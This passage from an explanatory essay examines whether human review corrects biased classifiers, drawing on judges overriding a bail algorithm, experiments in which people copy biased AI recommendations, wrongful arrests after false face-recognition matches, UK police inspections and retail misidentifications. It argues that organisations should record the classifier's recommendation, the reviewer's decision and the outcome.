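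Albright applies her result to the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness. When the software was criticized, its maker replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that hospitals use to select patients. Kentucky's judges also had many other facts, and the recommendation they received still changed their decisions.

### Judges who override the algorithm

A reviewer who disagrees with a classifier may be wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how often judges in a large American city improved decisions by overriding an algorithm that had long recommended whether to release or detain each defendant.

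A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is just as good at predicting it, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 700 of 1,000 defendants, they asked how many of the 700 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. As in the New York studies, some of those 700 had been in jail, so the researchers used other judges' records to estimate what they would have done if released.

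Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. In these cases, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The better and worse judges had similar politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case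 gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

These results are evidence against the view that human discretion will correct a classifier, at least in this city. (In the Dane County trial, by contrast, judges generally did better than the tool would have done alone.) The successful 10% show that human review can work, but a court would first have to identify which judges do it well. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees.

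### Copying a system's bias

Bail judges often reject an algorithm's advice, but people in experiments sometimes follow it even when it is plainly biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of each race about equally often, while those who had a biased one chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. The participants didn't have to work with the people they chose, so real recruiters might be more careful.

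People can also keep a classifier's bias after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers sort pictures of simulated tissue samples by whether they showed an invented disease. Some volunteers had help from an AI that consistently got one kind of sample wrong. They copied the error and kept making it when they later worked without the AI. The task was artificial and the volunteers weren't experienced doctors, so the effect could be smaller in a hospital. Still, an employer that drops a biased screening tool can't assume its recruiters will go back to judging as they did before.

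### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US that followed a false face match. Most of those arrested were Black. In some cases, the police could have seen the mistake without technical knowledge. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the woman in the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in New York in April 2025. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and the man the police wanted was 5 feet 6.

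Other victims spent much longer in jail. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months there after a program matched him to a grainy picture of someone whose face was partly hidden by a hood. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for a fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

Having a person compare the suspect's face with the match is a weak safeguard because the face recognition program has already searched thousands or millions of photographs for the faces most like the suspect's. If the top result is the wrong person, he will probably look a lot like the right one. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the programs are often more accurate than people, so reviewers may be unable to correct the programs' errors. A witness picking the same man from a set of photographs is weaker evidence than it seems,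 since the witness may be responding to the same resemblance, and in some cases the police also hinted at the answer. Evidence of a suspect's height or whereabouts is better because the program didn't use it to choose the match.

Nine arrests is few compared with the 2,878 that New York's police alone made after face searches in the first five years they used them, but the nine include only documented cases, and nobody knows how many others there were. Some police also skip the human check. *Biometrics* (2026), from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that New York's police skipped a supervisor's check in around 8,700 of about 26,000 searches.

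### What British inspectors found

According to police inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. So operators and investigating officers had to review the results of about 216,000 searches, or roughly 590 a day.

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a suitable image. The Home Office then asked the inspectorate to inspect how forces used the searches. The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, is the most direct test so far of the claim that police procedures protect people from the program's bias.

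Some investigators didn't know that a possible match is a lead rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. Some acted on matches without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred images and images with several faces in them. CaraComp notes that police didn't always log their searches, so the inspectors may have missed some mistakes.

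The Information Commissioner's Office audited five police forces and found that they complied with data protection rules less well when searching stored images than when using live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

Officers can also introduce bias before the program compares any faces. South Wales Police officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for a match. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested in the area. Relative to their share of arrests, people from ethnic minorities were about 2.6 times as likely as white people to be scanned ((24 ÷ 11) ÷ (76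 ÷ 89)). Only about 65 of the people scanned were from ethnic minorities, and arrests are an imperfect benchmark. But if officers' choices caused the disparity, even a program that made no mistakes would not remove it. The force says it is reviewing its approach.

### The government's response

A week before the inspectors published their report, the Home Office announced new laws that would let the planned watchdog seek court injunctions to stop forces from using the technology if they broke the rules. Police would have to use independently tested programs, with tests for bias by age, gender and race. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed the plans and stressed that "a real police officer" would make the final decision.

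Testing programs for bias should help, but many of the inspectors' findings were about officers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific obligations for the people authorised to use the technology, and the government also plans a binding code of practice. How much difference these measures would make depends on details the government hasn't published. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plans but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He also asked how anyone would enforce the separate code planned for shops and other businesses.

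### Shops

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff had little training and often used poor photographs. False matches led them to confront customers, throw some out, and search an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

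The Commission's 2023 complaint describes how the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single person in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Anyone who saw the full list would have known that most of the alerts were false, but an employee who saw only one on a phone had no obvious reason to doubt it.

In British shops, companies have blamed staff for mistakes involving facial recognition. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how Sainsbury's staff ordered Warren Rajah out of a London supermarket. Sainsbury's said staff had approached the wrong man after an alert about somebody else, so this "was not an issue with the facial recognition technology". Facewatch, which supplies the system, blamed human error both in this case and after staff at another chain accused Byron Long of stealing £75 worth of goods on a visit when he had bought a packet of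 cat treats.

These explanations may well be true. But a shop that gives its staff an alert and a few seconds to act on it should expect some of them to pick the wrong person, and it can change its training and procedures. The shop and its supplier are responsible for the whole arrangement, including how easily staff can make a mistake.

### How a reputation for neutrality can do harm

The police defend face searches by saying that a human reviewer protects against the software's errors, whereas the shops and their supplier say that the employee caused the error. Both accounts draw attention away from whoever chose the system and decided how people should use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer or employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

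A reputation for neutrality makes this easier. People who assume the software is impartial will look for another explanation when something goes wrong, or doubt the person who complains. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face to establish that he wasn't on its watchlist. The experiments in which people were less angry about discrimination by an algorithm are consistent with this, although later work found the reverse.

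A classifier's good reputation may also make reviewers less careful. The Home Office describes the program that police can start using in 2027 as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". A program can fit that description in a test with sharp photographs and still make uneven errors on the blurred images that inspectors found officers submitting. An officer who has heard that the program is unbiased has less reason to question its results. This effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The experiments with biased recommendations show that people follow them, but not that they do so because they believe the machine is neutral.

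### Distrust and recorded scores

People don't always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human. The judges Angelova studied often overrode their algorithm. But distrust reduces bias only if people choose well which results to reject. A reviewer who rejects a random half of all face matches will halve both the false positives and the correct matches in every group, so the ratio of false positives between groups will stay the same.

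A better defence of classifiers is that they make discrimination easier to prove. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein point out that a manager who turned down a woman may hide his reasons or not know them. With a classifier, an investigator can rerun the decision and check what the classifier was trained to predict, provided the employer has kept the records and will share them.

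Records can also expose human bias. Because South Wales Police kept count of the people its officers scanned, the campaign group Big Brother Watch could ask whom they had scanned, but nobody keeps a similar count of the people officers look at more closely without scanning them.

Even when a classifier's score is on file, a reviewer's reasons for agreeing with it can stay hidden. To tell which reviewers improve on a classifier, an organisation needs to record the classifier's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and what happened afterwards. Angelova and colleagues could tell good overrides from bad ones because the city's courts had kept all three records for years.
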